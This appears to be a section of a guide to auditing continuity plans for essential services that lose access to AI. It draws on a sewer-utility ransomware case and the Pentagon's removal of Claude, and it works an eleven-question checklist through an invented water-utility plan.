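No operator or regulator appears to have published results from a planned test of running an essential service without AI. The closest evidence comes from organisations that lost software without choosing to.

In 2021 ransomware hit the control software of a sewer utility. Staff switched to manual operation and made more rounds of the equipment, and the sewer system kept working normally, according to WaterISAC's *Water Sector Cybersecurity Incident Case Study #003*. The utility did not pay the ransom. The designers had built the system so that people could run it by hand, which may not be possible in a plant designed around AI.

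The Pentagon's removal of Claude provides a little evidence about working without AI. An official said in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that some staff went back to querying large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. A contractor's chief executive described a loss of productivity, but nobody gave a figure for it. He also expected that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, much longer than the seven months the removal eventually took.

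Some Pentagon staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Operators in a live test might also keep using the AI, particularly if it makes their jobs easier, so an auditor should check the system's logs to confirm that the AI was off.

### Five ways a plan fails

| How the plan fails | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| It gives the level as staff or equipment | "Two operators on call", with no volume of water |
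| The fallback uses the same vendor or model | Nobody can name the model inside the backup product |
| Two functions count on the same generators or people | One hire firm or retired engineer appears in several plans |
| Planners set it before AI use grew | It lists more trained operators than the payroll does |
| Nobody has authority to accept reduced service | "Management will decide", with no named post for nights and weekends |

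Using several vendors solves only part of the second problem. Fortune reported that the defence company Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because it did not depend on any single provider of language models. But staff can miss a new model's mistakes at first. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* warned that people will look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

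Double counting is hard to find because each plan can be sound on its own. If a hire firm has 20 generators and has promised ten each to a waterworks, a hospital and a telephone company, only someone who reads all three plans will notice that the firm is ten generators short.

A fallback can be delayed if no one has been named in advance to decide on it. If the tanks were empty, the utility's managers would have only four hours to agree to reduced service, because the start time is eight hours and the limit is 12. A named shift supervisor could decide in minutes.

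### An auditor's checklist

The table applies eleven questions to an invented plan for the water utility. Failing any one of them is enough to reject the plan, because good records can't make up for a missing chlorine dose.

| Question | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan state both the quantity and the quality of the output? | 60% of normal volume, with chlorine inside the legal range | Pass |
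| Does it specify which AI is lost and with how much notice? | All frontier models, without notice | Pass |
| Does the fallback start within the maximum tolerable downtime, counted from the withdrawal? | 8 hours, against a limit of 12 | Pass |
| Are there enough named people for every post, with recent practice? | 11 employees and 30 reservists, all tested this year | Pass |
| Will stocks last until new deliveries arrive? | 30 days of chemicals, from a supplier that has shown it can deliver without AI | Pass |
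| Does every part of the fallback work without the AI that is lost? | A phone app calculates the chlorine dose from hand tests, using the same model as the plant | Fail |
| Has someone checked who else counts on the same people, equipment and fuel? | Twelve reservists have also promised to help the next town | Fail |
| Can someone on duty at 3 a.m. start the fallback and accept reduced service? | The shift supervisor can, and has named deputies | Pass |
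| Is the plan newer than the last AI purchase? | Managers revised it a month after the purchase | Pass |
| Has an outsider seen the fallback deliver the stated output? | An engineer measured it during a one-day live test | Pass |
| Has someone committed next year's money? | The regulator has approved it | Pass |

The plan passes nine of the eleven questions, or 82%, which would exceed CISA's 80% threshold. The live test didn't reveal either fault. The utility had switched off the plant's AI but not the app, whose maker had added an AI model in a routine update. All the reservists were available because the next town didn't need them that day.

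In a general withdrawal, the 12 shared reservists might all go to the next town. Of the other 18, about 13 could come if a quarter were unavailable. Adding its 11 employees would give the utility 24 people, enough for four round-the-clock posts instead of six. It could staff the lowest acceptable level but not the 60% level it has promised.

A printed dosing table would fix the first fault at almost no cost, as long as operators practise with it. Twelve more reservists would cost about $118,000 a year. Until the utility has recruited them, it should tell the city to plan on boiled water.
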